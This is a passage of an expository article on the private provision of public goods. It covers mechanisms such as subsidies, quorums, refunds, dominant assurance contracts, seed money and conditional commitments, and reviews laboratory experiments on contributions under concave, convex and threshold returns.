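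In the school example, such a benefactor could be a developer who owns 50 of the homes. If the developer would otherwise lose $1 million, paying the entire $100,000 still leaves it $900,000 better off. Without such a benefactor, the owners may need an all-or-nothing agreement. If the agreement raises the full $100,000, an owner's potential loss only has to be just over $10,000 to justify a $10,000 gift, down from about $641,000 without the agreement.

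### Assumptions and criticisms

The theory assumes that people know the return curve and what everyone else has given, that they maximise expected value, and that giving a unit of money or time is the same sacrifice for every contributor. It also leaves out people who oppose the public good, such as those who would prefer a school to close. Oliver and colleagues admitted that full information is often unrealistic and that people rarely make decisions strictly one after another.

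In *Whatever Happened to Critical Mass Theory?* (2001), Oliver and Marwell discuss how other researchers responded to their theory. Michael Macy replaced its calculating contributors with people who repeat what has worked for them before and whose choices are partly random. HyoJoung Kim and Peter Bearman let people's interest change under the influence of those they know, and found that collective action requires the most interested people to be well connected. Susanne Lohmann used data on the Leipzig protests of 1989 to 1991 to argue that protest grows when moderates join early, which challenges the importance the theory gives to unusually committed people.

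Some disagreements about inequality come from small differences between models. In Oliver and Marwell's simulations, rich people with a mild interest in the public good could give part of what they had, so unequal resources generally helped the group. In models where people must give everything or nothing, such people give nothing, and inequality often does harm. Oliver and Marwell accept that all-or-nothing models may describe movements that demand all their members' possessions, but they think partial giving is more common.

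Oliver and Marwell also counted how other researchers had used their work. Of 223 articles that cited it, about two thirds mentioned it only in passing, and 19 summarised it in detail or built on it. Oliver and Marwell concede that few data support their models in detail, and that there is little evidence that agreements solve the start-up problem, as they had expected. They suspect that people more often start contributing because they expect their example to influence others. They still defend the distinction between accelerating and decelerating returns and the claim that small groups are often at the core of collective action, but they no longer look for a general law about group size or inequality. They conclude that "there are no general principles of collective action" until one specifies the kind of action.

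## Mechanisms that change the return a contributor faces

A group whose members contribute too little can sometimes change its rules. A new rule has to raise the private gain from contributing at the point where contributions stop. Under diminishing returns, that point comes after the first few contributors, but under increasing or step returns it often comes before anyone has contributed. A rule that helps under one type of returns can therefore be useless or even harmful under the other.

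### Subsidies and matching gifts

In the concave row of the five-player example, two players contribute at a cost of 6 each, although four would be efficient. The fourth contribution returns 3 to its contributor and the fifth returns 1, so any subsidy between 3 and 5 per contribution leads exactly four players to contribute. A subsidy of 4 costs 16, which the group can raise by taxing all five players 3.20 each. The contributors then end up with 18.80 and the free-rider with 20.80, compared with 10 and 16 before. Whoever sets the subsidy has to know the marginal returns around the efficient level, because a subsidy above 5 would bring in the fifth contribution, which costs more than the group gains from it.

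The tax weakens the subsidy slightly if players realise that they pay a fifth of every subsidy, including their own. A subsidy of 4 is then worth 3.20 to the player who claims it, which is still enough. But a subsidy can have no effect if the government pays it out of money that would otherwise have gone to the public good. A donor who gives a dollar and gets 20 cents back has then paid 80 cents and added 80 cents to the good, as if there were no subsidy. Andreoni points out that subsidies are neutral in the standard model, where donors care only about the total, but not if donors also enjoy giving.

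A matching gift lowers the price of the good in a different way. If an outside donor adds one unit for each unit that a player gives, the first contribution in the concave row returns 9 + 7 = 16 to its contributor and the second returns 5 + 3 = 8. A third would return only 1, because the group can use no more than five units. Two players still contribute, so the match doubles the group's total to four units without increasing what the players give.

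When people can give any amount, a match can also increase what they give. In the square-root example with five identical players, the players give 100 in total without a match, and the efficient amount is 2,500. With a match of four to one, each unit a player gives adds five units to the good, so the player gets the same return as the whole group would get from one unmatched unit. The players then give 500, and the match adds 2,000. If a tax of 400 on each player pays for the match, each finishes with 500, up from 180 when each gave 20 without a match.

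Under convex returns, the same tools have to raise the return on the first contribution above its cost of 6. A one-to-one match in the convex row raises that return to only 1 + 3 = 4, so nobody starts. A two-to-one match raises it to 9, so somebody always gains by starting. A flat subsidy would have to be more than 5 per contribution, or over 25 in total, to remove the equilibrium in which nobody contributes.

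Unequal subsidies are much cheaper. Suppose an organiser promises one player slightly more than 5 for contributing, a second slightly more than 3 and a third slightly more than 1. The first gains by contributing, whatever the others do. The second gains as long as the first contributes, the third gains as long as the first two do, and the last two need no payment. Payments of just over 9 in total secure full contribution, which is worth 95 to the group. But each player has to know what the organiser promised the others, and the later players may resent being paid less for the same contribution.

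### A tax on unusual requests

A subsidy requires someone to know how much the members value the good, and members have reasons to hide this. Theodore Groves and John Ledyard proposed a tax scheme in 1977 that gets around the problem. Each of n people (at least three) requests an amount of the good, which may be negative, and the government provides the sum of the requests. Person i, who requests mᵢ, pays a fixed share of the total cost plus

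(γ/2) × [((n − 1)/n) × (mᵢ − average of the others' requests)² − variance of the others' requests].

The positive number γ sets how heavily the scheme taxes unusual requests. The variance term makes the taxes add up to exactly the cost of the good, and no one can affect this term in their own tax.

If a unit of the good costs 1, asking for one more unit costs person i

share + γ × (mᵢ − average of all requests).

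People keep asking for more of the public good until their own cost of another unit equals their marginal benefit. Across all n people, the cost shares sum to 1 and the deviations from the average sum to zero, so the marginal benefits sum to 1, the cost of a unit. This is the condition for an efficient amount. The government does not need to know anyone's preferences.

For example, suppose five people have the square-root payoffs used earlier, but with valuations a of 4, 8, 10, 12 and 16. Without the scheme, only the person with the highest valuation gives, and the total is 16² = 256. With equal shares and γ = 0.001, the five request 380, 460, 500, 540 and 620, which add up to the efficient total of 2,500. Each pays a tax of between about 495 and 507. The person who values the good least gets a benefit of 400 but pays 507, so they would have been better off with no public good.

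Groves and Ledyard (1980), in *The Existence of Efficient and Incentive Compatible Equilibria with Public Goods*, note that in extreme cases the tax can exceed a person's wealth. In their example, everyone in a group except one person would spend any amount on the good. That person doesn't care about the good and cannot afford the tax, whatever they request. Groves and Ledyard prove that an equilibrium exists if, roughly speaking, every efficient outcome leaves at least a small amount of private consumption. They also require production and preferences to be convex, which rules out increasing returns in production.

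So the scheme suits concave returns. It also needs a government that can make people pay, because the person with a valuation of 4 in the example would never join voluntarily. Groves and Ledyard note that later mechanisms by Leonid Hurwicz and Mark Walker avoid this problem, because their equilibria include the Lindahl allocations, which never leave anyone worse off than they would be without the public good.

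### Quorums

Committees often refuse to take decisions unless enough members attend. Myatt and Wallace analyse such a quorum as a way of deliberately throwing away output. Under concave returns, a member who skips a meeting loses little, because the others will still decide almost as well. But if the absence leaves the meeting below its quorum, the committee decides nothing and the member loses the whole benefit.

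In the concave row, a quorum of three changes the marginal returns from 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1 to 0, 0, 21, 3 and 1. Contribution by three players is now an equilibrium, since a player who dropped out would save 6 and lose 21. The total payoff rises from 68 to 87. But the quorum also creates a start-up problem. The first contributor now loses 6 instead of gaining 3, so zero contribution becomes an equilibrium too.

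This is why the best target is usually below the efficient level. Contributors prevail in the long run only if one person's benefit covers everybody's costs, which is the condition for risk dominance. A quorum of three meets this condition, with a benefit of 21 and a total cost of 18. With a quorum of four, the benefit and the total cost are both 24, so four contributors and none have the same potential. Because there are five ways to choose four contributors, in the long run the group has four about five sixths of the time and none the rest. The average total payoff is 80, less than the 87 from a quorum of three. If the cost were slightly higher, the group would nearly always have no contributors. If each contribution cost 5.50 instead of 6, four contributors would prevail in the long run.

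In Myatt and Wallace's example, four players can each contribute up to 2.5 units at a cost of one half per unit, and each player's benefit is the square root of the total. Without a quorum they contribute 1 unit in total, while the efficient total is 10, the most they can give. The best quorum is 4, where one player's benefit of 2 equals the cost of all four units. With a quorum of 10, one player's benefit would be 3.16 and the total cost 5, so the group would usually provide nothing.

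They also prove that a planner should discard either all the output at a given level of contributions or none of it. The group loses this output only while it is at that level, and the more the planner discards, the less time the group spends there. So if discarding some of it is worthwhile, discarding all of it is too. When players choose almost at random, however, a quorum hardly changes what they do, and it is better not to have one.

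A quorum costs no money and requires knowing only how many people contributed, not who they were. Its weakness is credibility, because a group of two that has already done the work would rather keep a benefit of 16 than throw it away. Bengt Holmström argued in 1982 that team members would not carry out a threat to throw away their own benefit and need an outsider to enforce it.

### Refunds

A refund removes the opposite risk of paying for a good that is never provided. Suppose a good is worth 25 to each of five players and is provided only if all five contribute 6 each. The table shows what a player gains by contributing under several arrangements.

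| Arrangement | If nobody else contributes | If all four others do |
|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | −6 | +19 |
| Refund if the good is not provided | 0 | +19 |
| Refund plus a payment of 1 if the good is not provided | +1 | +19 |
| Reward of 10 for each contributor if it is provided | −6 | +29 |
| Four contributions already paid for by an outsider | +19 | −6 |

With a refund, a lone contributor neither gains nor loses by dropping out, so zero contribution is still an equilibrium, as in Palfrey and Rosenthal's game.

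Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, find a stronger effect when people can choose how much to offer. Suppose two neighbours each value a streetlight at 60, and it costs 100. If their offers reach 100, they get the light, and otherwise they get their money back. Any pair of offers that adds up to exactly 100 is an equilibrium as long as neither is above 60, because a neighbour who offered less would lose the light. It is also an equilibrium if both offer nothing, since neither would pay 100 alone.

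Bagnoli and Lipman rule out this second equilibrium by excluding dominated offers. An offer is dominated if some other offer never does worse and sometimes does better. An offer above 60 is dominated because, if the light is built, the neighbour pays more than it is worth to them. If neither neighbour offers more than 60, an offer below 40 can never produce the light, so it is also dominated. Each therefore offers at least 40, and if the total falls short of 100, either would be willing to make up the difference. For larger groups, Bagnoli and Lipman also require an equilibrium to survive small mistakes by the other players. They prove that all the remaining equilibria are efficient and that no one pays more than the good is worth to them.

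This result depends on each neighbour trusting the other to avoid dominated offers. A neighbour who expects the other to offer nothing does no worse by offering nothing too. The result also assumes that people know each other's valuations, although Bagnoli and Lipman argue that a small amount of uncertainty would not change it much.

Refunds work better when a good is provided only if contributions reach a threshold than when a smaller contribution buys less of the good. In another of Bagnoli and Lipman's examples, two people each value a first streetlight at 1 and a second at 0.7. The first costs 1 and the second 1.3, so both are worth buying. To pay for both, at least one person has to offer 1 or more. That person could save 1 by offering 1 less and would lose only the second light, which is worth 0.7 to them.

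The solution is to collect for one light at a time. Each round has its own all-or-nothing target, and a person who holds back in the second round loses the second light and cannot draw on the money already spent on the first. Bagnoli and Lipman prove that this leads to the efficient number of lights, although they need to assume more about how people reason than with a single light. Collecting this way can divide a concave return into a series of steps. Unlike a quorum, it lets the group keep each light it has already paid for.

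### Paying people if the project fails

*The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) begins with a town that has to build a six-foot dike before a flood. A person who works on a dike that stays too low loses 100 in wasted effort. If the dike succeeds, each worker gets 900 and anyone who stayed at home gets 950. The mayor first announces that work will begin only if enough people turn up. This removes the risk of wasted effort, but a person still does better by staying at home if the others will build the dike anyway. The mayor then announces that work will begin only if everyone agrees to help. Now the town floods if anyone stays at home, so it is an equilibrium for everyone to contribute.

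Economists call this kind of all-or-nothing agreement an *assurance contract*. It makes free-riding and wasted effort unprofitable, but nobody agreeing is still an equilibrium. Even a slight inconvenience, such as walking to the town hall to sign up, gives people a reason to stay home if they expect others to.

In Tabarrok's *dominant assurance contract* (the third row of the table), if too few people accept, an entrepreneur pays those who did. If all five players must accept, a player who accepts gains 19 if the other four also accept and 1 if any of them declines. Accepting is therefore dominant, and zero contribution is no longer an equilibrium. Since everyone accepts, the entrepreneur never has to pay.

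The entrepreneur collects 30 from the players in this example, which just covers the cost. A monopolist could charge each player almost 25 and keep nearly all the gains. Tabarrok expects competition between entrepreneurs to bring the price down to the cost of the good.

If the good needs contributions from only three of the five players, the contract can require just three to accept. Exactly three then accept in every pure equilibrium, and the other two free-ride. There is still no equilibrium in which nobody accepts, because any player could then accept and collect the payment. But the players again compete over who pays. Accepting is dominant only if everyone must accept, or if the entrepreneur can keep those who refuse from using the good.

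Uncertainty about valuations makes the entrepreneur's promise expensive. Tabarrok considers a large group whose valuations are equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The most profitable contract requires about half of them to accept, and sets the payment after failure about equal to the price after success. It fails half the time, and the entrepreneur then has to make the payments. Providing the good every time would be efficient, because in this example it costs nothing to produce. With 100 people whose valuations are more tightly clustered around one half, the most profitable contract instead requires all 100 to accept.

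Large rewards for success and small payments for failure have different effects. Zhang (2026), in *Blockchain Participation Games with Upfront Contribution Commitment*, studies computer operators who can reserve capacity for a shared task on a blockchain, a database that many independent computers maintain together. The system selects some operators at random, and the task succeeds if at least k of those selected have reserved capacity. Everyone who reserves capacity bears the cost, even if the system does not select them, but the rewards depend on success.

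If the task needs two or more operators (k ≥ 2), universal abstention is an equilibrium however large the rewards are, because a single operator who joined would pay the cost, fail to complete the task and receive nothing. Similarly, in the fourth row of the table, raising the reward from 10 to 1,000 leaves the lone contributor's loss at 6. If k is 1, a large enough reward removes the abstention equilibrium. For higher thresholds, Zhang suggests paying for preparation before the task succeeds, or coordinating when operators join.

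Rewards for success can still keep a group together once it has started. In a very large group, success is almost certain and hardly any contributor is pivotal, so the expected rewards must cover the whole cost of contributing. Zhang also finds that paying operators for registering can attract some who never reserve any capacity. If all operators are equally likely to be selected, paying only for verified work adds no expense. If their chances differ, combining registration payments with payments for verified work can be cheaper.

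### Seed money

Fundraisers often announce a large gift before they ask the public for money. In 1998, Andreoni set out a theory of this practice for goods that are useless until contributions reach a minimum. The first gift can solve the start-up problem without reaching that minimum, as long as it reduces the remainder to an amount that one donor would be willing to pay.

For the streetlight that costs 100 and is worth 60 to each neighbour, a seed gift of just over 40 makes it worthwhile for one neighbour to pay the rest. In the five-player step row, where the good needs three contributions, an outsider has to provide two, because with only one, the next player's contribution would still leave the good one short. In the convex row, the outsider has to provide three units, and the remaining two then return 7 and 9.

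The required seed gift can be very large when each donor values the good at much less than it costs. If a hospital wing costs $1 million and is worth at most $5,000 to any one donor, the seed gift has to be more than $995,000 to remove the equilibrium in which nobody gives. Smaller gifts may still help by changing what donors expect of each other. List and Reiley (2002), in *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving*, found that contributions to a university campaign rose nearly sixfold when seed money increased from 10 to 67 per cent of the goal.

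Under concave returns, seed money crowds out other gifts. If an outsider provides two units in the concave row, the next contribution returns only 5, so the two players who would otherwise have contributed don't. A donor would do better to match players' contributions.

### Giving over time

Many projects receive money or work in instalments, which lets people see whether others are contributing before they give more, but also tempts them to wait. Admati and Perry (1991), in *Joint Projects without Commitment*, analyse two partners who take turns contributing to a project until they finish it. Neither can recover what they have put in. Admati and Perry find that the partners may fail to complete projects that would be worth more than they cost.

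The two neighbours and their streetlight illustrate why. Suppose a payoff counts for 10 per cent less if it comes one turn later. A neighbour who waits for the other to finish gets the 60 one turn late, which is worth 54, so neither will pay a final instalment of more than 6. Working backwards, the instalment before it can be at most about 10.3, the one before that 8.3, and the one before that 6.7. Earlier instalments keep shrinking because the light is more turns away, and all the instalments together never add up to more than 60, however many there are. The neighbours therefore never start paying for a light that costs 100, although it is worth 120 to the pair. When they contribute money, they finish only a light that one of them would have bought alone.

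Admati and Perry show that the outcome is efficient if the partners instead make pledges and pay only once the pledges cover the cost. Like a refund, this protects a partner who pledges early from losing money if the other stops.

In 2000, Leslie Marx and Steven Matthews reached a more hopeful conclusion about irreversible gifts. In their model, all members can give in every round, and they see only the running total. If the members are patient, have similar preferences and have enough rounds, they can nearly complete the project in some equilibria. They give a little at a time and stop if the total falls behind schedule. Thomas Schelling had made a similar point in 1960 about small steps.

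In the laboratory game with ten players and €10 each, every euro contributed returns 20 cents to each player, so a player who gives €10 loses €8 on net. Suppose the benefit also jumps at completion, with each player getting a €2 bonus if all ten give everything. In a single round, this bonus is too small to make giving worthwhile, because a player who holds back €10 saves €8 and loses only the €2 bonus.

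Suppose instead that there are three rounds, and everyone gives €4 in the first, €4 in the second and €2 in the third. Each round of delay again makes a payoff count for 10 per cent less. If anyone gives less than the agreed amount, everyone stops giving.

| Round | Gift | Saved by holding back | Lost by holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €4 | €3.20 | €6.84 |
| 2 | €4 | €3.20 | €3.60 |
| 3 | €2 | €1.60 | €2.00 |

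A player who holds back in the last round loses the bonus. A player who holds back in the second round also loses the others' last gifts, which would have brought a net gain of €2. Each step is small enough that the remaining benefits outweigh the gain from keeping the money, so the players can give in three steps an amount they would not give all at once.

The bonus is essential in this example because the players know which round is last. Without it, nobody would give in the third round, so players would lose nothing by holding back in the second, and therefore nothing by holding back in the first. If the rounds can go on indefinitely, even linear returns without a bonus can sustain giving. The players could give €5, then €2.50, then €1.25 and so on, each time risking less than they expect to gain from future rounds. Their giving would approach the full €10 without reaching it. But in both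 versions, never giving anything is also an equilibrium.

*Achieving Efficiency in Dynamic Contribution Games* (Cvitanić and Georgiadis, 2016) studies partners whose project pays off only when they finish it, such as a new company that they hope to sell. Each partner works harder as the project nears completion, because the reward is closer. If no partner would take on the project alone, there is also an equilibrium in which nobody ever works on it.

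Cvitanić and Georgiadis find that even when partners finish a project, they work too little because each gets only a share of the reward. Partners also do too much of their work early, because faster progress encourages the others to work harder later. Cvitanić and Georgiadis propose that partners pay into a savings account while the project is under way and receive a larger reward at the end, so that each in effect earns the project's full value. The payments rise as the project advances, which cancels the advantage of working early.

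The partners need enough cash to make these payments. If progress is predictable, the payments can also depend on the date, and partners who keep to the efficient schedule pay nothing. If progress is uncertain, the account balances only on average, so somebody has to cover any shortfall.

### Conditional commitments

Players can commit in advance to respond to what the others contribute, instead of watching each other over many rounds. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (Gudmundsson and Hougaard, 2026) considers commitments written as smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that nobody can change once they are in place. Each player deposits money along with a rule that sets their contribution for every combination of the others' contributions. A central contract then searches for a set of contributions consistent with all the rules, carries it out and returns any unused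 deposits.

For public goods with linear returns, they recommend matching the average contribution of the others, rounded down to a whole unit. Suppose five players can each give up to 10 units and all adopt this rule. Everyone giving 10 is then consistent with the rule. If one player instead commits to giving nothing, the other four each face an average of 7.5, so they give 7. Applying the rule again lowers their contributions to 5, then 3, 2, 1 and finally 0. The free-rider gets nothing from the public good, so free-riding is no longer profitable, even though it was the dominant strategy in the original game.

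If the others rounded up, a player could commit to 9 units and save one, because the others would still give 10. Rounding down prevents this, and a player who rounds down never ends up worse off than if nobody had contributed.

But the same rules are consistent with everybody giving nothing, or any other common amount. Gudmundsson and Hougaard assume that players judge a set of rules by the outcome they like best among those consistent with it, which here is everyone giving 10. A contract that implemented the highest consistent contributions would have the same effect. Neither solution helps if the players commit to giving nothing regardless of what others do, which is still an equilibrium. The model also assumes that the players know each other's payoffs.

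*Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* proves that with a rich enough set of conditional commitments, a one-shot game has an equilibrium for every feasible combination of payoffs that gives each player at least what they could guarantee for themselves. Full contribution can therefore be an equilibrium whenever everyone would gain from it, whatever the return function. Many other outcomes can be equilibria too, so the players still have to agree on which commitments to make.

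## Experiments with people

Laboratory experiments cast doubt on two assumptions behind most of the theory so far, that people understand the game and that they care only about their own payoff. Ledyard (1994), in *Public Goods: A Survey of Experimental Research*, describes an experiment in which four students each receive $5 and put as much of it as they like into a pot, which the experimenter doubles and shares equally among them. Each dollar returns only 50 cents to the person who gives it, so self-interested players would give nothing. Groups typically give between $8 and $12 of their combined $20. If they play repeatedly, contributions usually start at about half of what people have and then decline.

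This game has linear returns, so experiments with it cannot test the effect of curvature. According to Hauert and McAvoy, the notable exceptions to linear returns are games with a threshold, including "collective-risk" games in which a group must raise enough to avert a loss. Fewer experiments have used returns that rise or fall gradually.

### Diminishing returns

When each further token a player gives is less worthwhile than the one before, the equilibrium can lie between giving nothing and giving everything. People can then give either less or more than the equilibrium amount, and the experimenter can change that amount to see whether contributions change with it.

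In Keser's 1996 experiment, groups of four stayed together for 25 rounds. The public good had linear returns, but each token a player gave up was worth more than the last. A self-interested player's best choice was to give 35 per cent of the endowment, whatever the others did. Sefton and Steinberg (1996) ran ten rounds with groups of four that changed after every round, and set the equilibrium at 25 per cent of the endowment. In one version, this was a player's best choice whatever the others did, while in the other, the best choice depended on what the others gave. In both experiments, people gave about 50 per cent of their endowment on average.

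Menietti, Recalde and Vesterlund, in *Charitable Giving in the Laboratory*, find that in many such studies average contributions stay near half the endowment wherever the equilibrium is. Isaac and Walker (1998), for example, used concave returns and saw averages of around 50 per cent both when the symmetric equilibrium was about 20 per cent and when it was 50 per cent. Few choices matched the equilibrium exactly: 27 per cent in Keser's experiment, 12 to 18 per cent in Sefton and Steinberg's, and 12 to 20 per cent in Isaac and Walker's.

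The low figures for concave returns are weaker evidence against the theory than they seem. If every token costs the same to give, the theory predicts only the group's total contribution, so a player who gives more than an equal share may be making up for someone who gives less. But this does not explain an average contribution of 50 per cent when the prediction is 20.

Predictions about the direction of a change can be more accurate. In Kim's experiment, the public good had diminishing returns, with the marginal return falling ever more slowly as contributions rose. People gave more when group size was uncertain than when it was fixed at the same average, as the theory predicts. In the earlier square-root example, a player who values the good at a = 10 and knows that the others will give 100 gets a marginal return of 1, which just covers the cost. If the others are equally likely to give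 50 or 150, the expected marginal return is about 1.12, so the player gains by giving a little.

### Confusion or generosity?

In a linear game where the equilibrium is to contribute nothing, any mistake means contributing something, so a player who misreads the instructions can make the same choice as one who wants to help the others. Ledyard estimated that mistakes account for 20 to 25 per cent of contributions, and experiments by Andreoni (1995) and by Houser and Kurzban (2002) showed that some contributions are errors.

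Moving the equilibrium away from zero should have separated the two explanations, but the early designs confused players in a new way. Most used quadratic payoffs, which are hard to understand and change very little near the best choice. If missing the best choice by four tokens costs a player 16 cents, missing it by one token costs only 1 cent, so players have little reason to find the exact equilibrium.

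Menietti and colleagues therefore favour *piecewise linear* payoffs, which have straight sections joined at kinks. In a typical version, a player gains a fixed amount from each of the first three tokens they contribute and loses on each one after that, while the group gains from each token up to the seventh or ninth. The table compares these games with the two early experiments.

| Experiment | Group size | Rounds | Equilibrium | Average given | Choices exactly at equilibrium |
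|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keser | 4 | 25 | 35% | about 50% | 27% |
| Sefton and Steinberg | 4 | 10 | 25% | about 50% | 12–18% |
| Piecewise linear, pairs | 2 | 14 | 3 tokens | 3.2 tokens | 70% |
| Piecewise linear, low equilibrium | 4 | 11 | 3 of 10 tokens | 4.1 tokens | 51% |
| Piecewise linear, high equilibrium | 4 | 11 | 7 of 10 tokens | 6.7 tokens | 59% |

People followed the equilibrium much more closely in the simpler games, and they came closer to it with practice. In the groups of four, about a third of choices matched the equilibrium in the first round, and between 64 and 74 per cent did in the last.

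The two four-player games also give a rough way to separate mistakes from generosity. Generous people should give more than the equilibrium amount in both games. Confused people should choose amounts nearer the middle, giving too much in the low game, where the equilibrium is 3, and too little in the high game, where it is 7. Average contributions were 1.08 above the equilibrium in the low game and 0.33 below it in the high one. If mistakes move contributions towards the middle by the same amount in both games, and generosity adds the same amount to each, mistakes account for about 0.7 tokens and generosity for about 0.4. These assumptions are crude, partly because a generous player has less room to give extra above 7 than above 3. But generosity cannot explain why about a quarter of choices in the high game were below 7, since giving less than that hurt the player and everyone else.

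Decision times fit this account. Earlier studies of the linear game had found that quick decisions were more generous than slow ones and concluded that people's first impulse is to cooperate. In the piecewise linear games, quick decisions were more generous than slow ones when the equilibrium was low, but less generous when it was high. Quick contributions averaged near the middle of the possible range, and players who took longer contributed amounts closer to the equilibrium.

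Confusion probably inflates contributions, especially in early rounds and complicated games, but some people clearly give on purpose. In *The sophistication of conditional cooperators*, Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2022) studied how people's contributions depend on what others give, under several kinds of payoff. They found that the participants who matched others' contributions one for one in the linear game did so under nonlinear payoffs only when it made the group better off, a distinction that confused players would be unlikely to make.

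### When contributions encourage contributions

Convex returns make contributions strategic complements, and concave returns make them substitutes. Potters and Suetens (2009) tried to isolate this difference in *Cooperation in Experimental Games of Strategic Complements and Substitutes*. They paired 110 students for 30 rounds, and each student chose a number from 0 to 28 in every round. The choices were complements for about half the pairs and substitutes for the rest.

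The two games were otherwise very similar. Both had a single equilibrium, in which each player chose 14 and earned 27.71 points. The best joint outcome gave each player 41.94 points in both games, and in the versions where higher numbers helped the other player, reaching it required both players to choose 25.5. The most a player could earn by exploiting a fully cooperative partner was also the same in both games.

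On a scale where 0 is the equilibrium and 1 is full cooperation, pairs averaged 0.45 under complements and 0.20 under substitutes. About 40 per cent of pairs reached full cooperation and kept it up until near the end. These pairs were about equally common in both games, but they took an average of 7 rounds to reach it under complements and 14 under substitutes. Most of the overall difference came from the other pairs, who averaged 0.20 under complements and slightly below zero under substitutes.

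The players' best responses may explain this. If one player chooses 25.5, the other's selfish response under complements is 17.4, which is still above the equilibrium, and the pair averages about 21.5. Under substitutes the selfish response is 10.6, and the pair averages about 18. A cooperator paired with a self-interested player will look more cooperative as a pair under complements, even if the people are the same.

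Potters and Suetens conclude that contributions to a public good should be higher under increasing returns. This may be premature, because their games had only one equilibrium, whereas convex returns often produce two and a start-up problem. Players also lost more by cooperating with a selfish partner under complements. Mermer, Müller and Suetens (2021), in *Cooperation in infinitely repeated games of strategic complements and substitutes*, found that when games had no fixed end, players cooperated more under substitutes in the first rounds, apparently because this risk was smaller. The difference later disappeared because players under complements were more inclined to follow a partner's cooperative moves.

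*Cooperation and Strategic Complementarity* (Lappalainen, 2018) compared complementary contributions with ordinary linear ones. Players were placed in new groups of five for each of 20 rounds, and each had 10 tokens. In both games, each additional token cost more to give than the last. In the linear game, every token given was worth 3 points to each player. In the complementary game, a player's benefit was 3/8 of their own contribution times the others' total. The equilibrium in both games was 2 tokens each, and everyone earned 150 points if all players gave all their tokens. On average, people gave 3.26 tokens in the linear game and 6.43 in the complementary one.

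Complementarity may not account for all of this large gap, because the games also differ in how much a player can gain by giving less. If the other four give everything, a player in the linear game can earn 214 points by giving 2 tokens instead of 150 by giving 10. In the complementary game, the most a player can earn even then is 154 points, by giving 8. A player who gives nothing in that game also gets nothing from the joint project, so the good is not really open to free-riders.

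High contributions also cost players little. When the others averaged 6.43 tokens, the best response was about 5.3, and giving 6.43 instead cost a player little more than 1 point, or about 8 euro cents. Players then repeated the games in pairs. They gave 2.86 tokens in the linear game, where the equilibrium was 2, and 1.19 in the complementary game, where it was about 0.6. The theory correctly predicted that complementary contributions would fall sharply in smaller groups, but its prediction of the level in groups of five was far off.

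Fenig, Gallipoli and Halevy (2015), in *Complementarity in the Private Provision of Public Goods*, varied the strength of the complementarity. Four players with 20 tokens each played 20 rounds in changing groups. A player who gave g received

20 − g + 0.4 × (g₁^ρ + g₂^ρ + g₃^ρ + g₄^ρ)^(1/ρ).

If ρ is 1, this is the ordinary linear game. As ρ falls, equal contributions produce more of the good than unequal ones with the same total. The table shows how much a player gets back from contributing one more token when all four contribute the same amount, and how much the good is worth to each player if everyone contributes everything.

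| ρ | Return on one more token | Value of the good at full contribution | Equilibrium contribution | Contributions over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 32 | 0 | fell |
| 0.70 | 0.72 | 58 | 0 | fell |
| 0.65 | 0.84 | 68 | 0 | stayed level |
| 0.58 | 1.09 | 87 | 0 or 20 | rose towards 20 |
| 0.54 | 1.30 | 104 | 0 or 20 | rose towards 20 |

As soon as full contribution became an equilibrium, groups moved towards it. This is consistent with models in which players settle on the safer equilibrium, since contributions started well above zero. But at ρ = 0.65, contributions stayed up even though zero was the only equilibrium. Fenig and colleagues recorded the calculations that players made on screen before choosing and found no strong evidence of confusion. Many players had worked out which choice paid best and then deliberately gave more, or sometimes gave less to earn more than the others.

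This is good evidence that people respond to complementarity, but weaker evidence about convex returns. Doubling everyone's contribution doubles the amount of the good, so returns to scale are constant. The value of full contribution also more than triples from the top of the table to the bottom, and people might have given more for that reason alone.

### Rising returns with the total benefit held fixed

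Baker and Halloran (2018) avoided that problem in *Dynamic Contributions to a Public Project*. Groups of five had ten rounds to give up to 20 tokens each towards a project that needed 60. Players earned 10 cents for each token they kept. In one version, every token given paid each member 6 cents. In the other, the first 20 tokens paid each member 4 cents apiece, the next 20 paid 6 and the last 20 paid 8. The finished project was worth $3.60 to each member in both versions.

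Rising returns made no significant difference to the total given. The theory predicts this, because even the last tokens returned only 8 cents for every 10 they cost. But it also predicts that nobody gives anything, whereas the lowest group total was 12 tokens.

Baker and Halloran then added a bonus of 30 cents for each member if the group finished the project. The bonus was too small to make finishing an equilibrium in a single round, but large enough to make it one over ten rounds. With the bonus, about a third of groups finished when returns were constant and almost half when returns were rising, compared with about a fifth of groups without the bonus.

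The effect was strongest near the end, where incentives were clearest. With constant returns, a member who gives the last six tokens spends 60 cents and gets back five payments of 6 cents plus the bonus, which also comes to 60 cents. A single member can therefore finish the project without losing money once it has 54 tokens, or 49 with rising returns. Of the 25 groups that reached these totals before the last round, 23 finished. Reaching them was the difficult part. Only two groups in the whole experiment finished after giving fewer than 20 tokens in the first three rounds, and both had rising returns and the bonus.

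### Giving little by little

Schelling expected giving in small steps to help because it builds trust at little risk. In Marx and Matthews's theory, when players know which round is last, small steps help only if there is a bonus for reaching the target. *Giving Little by Little* (Duffy, Ochs and Vesterlund, 2007) tested both ideas with groups of three. Each player had 6 chips, each worth 10 cents to the player if kept or 5 cents to every member if given, up to a group target of 12 chips. Some groups had one round and others had four, and in some groups each member received an extra 10 cents if the group reached the target. Every participant played 15 games in changing groups.

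With the bonus, groups gave 3.0 chips on average in one round and 6.5 over four. They reached the target in none of the 300 one-round games and in 38 of the 300 four-round games. So more rounds helped, but far less than the most cooperative equilibrium would allow. Contributions also fell as people gained experience, even though experience might have taught them to coordinate.

More rounds also raised the average without the bonus, from 2.7 to 5.2 chips. Marx and Matthews's theory predicts no giving in either case. Duffy and colleagues found that the bonus increased giving somewhat in the four-round game, but they could not detect that it made the extra rounds more effective.

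The first results fit Schelling's explanation better. In the four-round games, players contributed in 34 to 38 per cent of cases after another member had just given, but in only 9 to 14 per cent after nobody else had. Duffy and colleagues then ran four rounds without a bonus and without telling players what the others had given. If players had given more because watching others built trust, contributions should have fallen back to the one-round level. Instead, they averaged 4.2 chips, so about 60 per cent of the increase remained. One possible reason is that players had four chances to give by mistake instead of one. Because the equilibrium was zero, mistakes could only raise the total, a problem that also affects the linear game.

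### Thresholds, refunds and seed money

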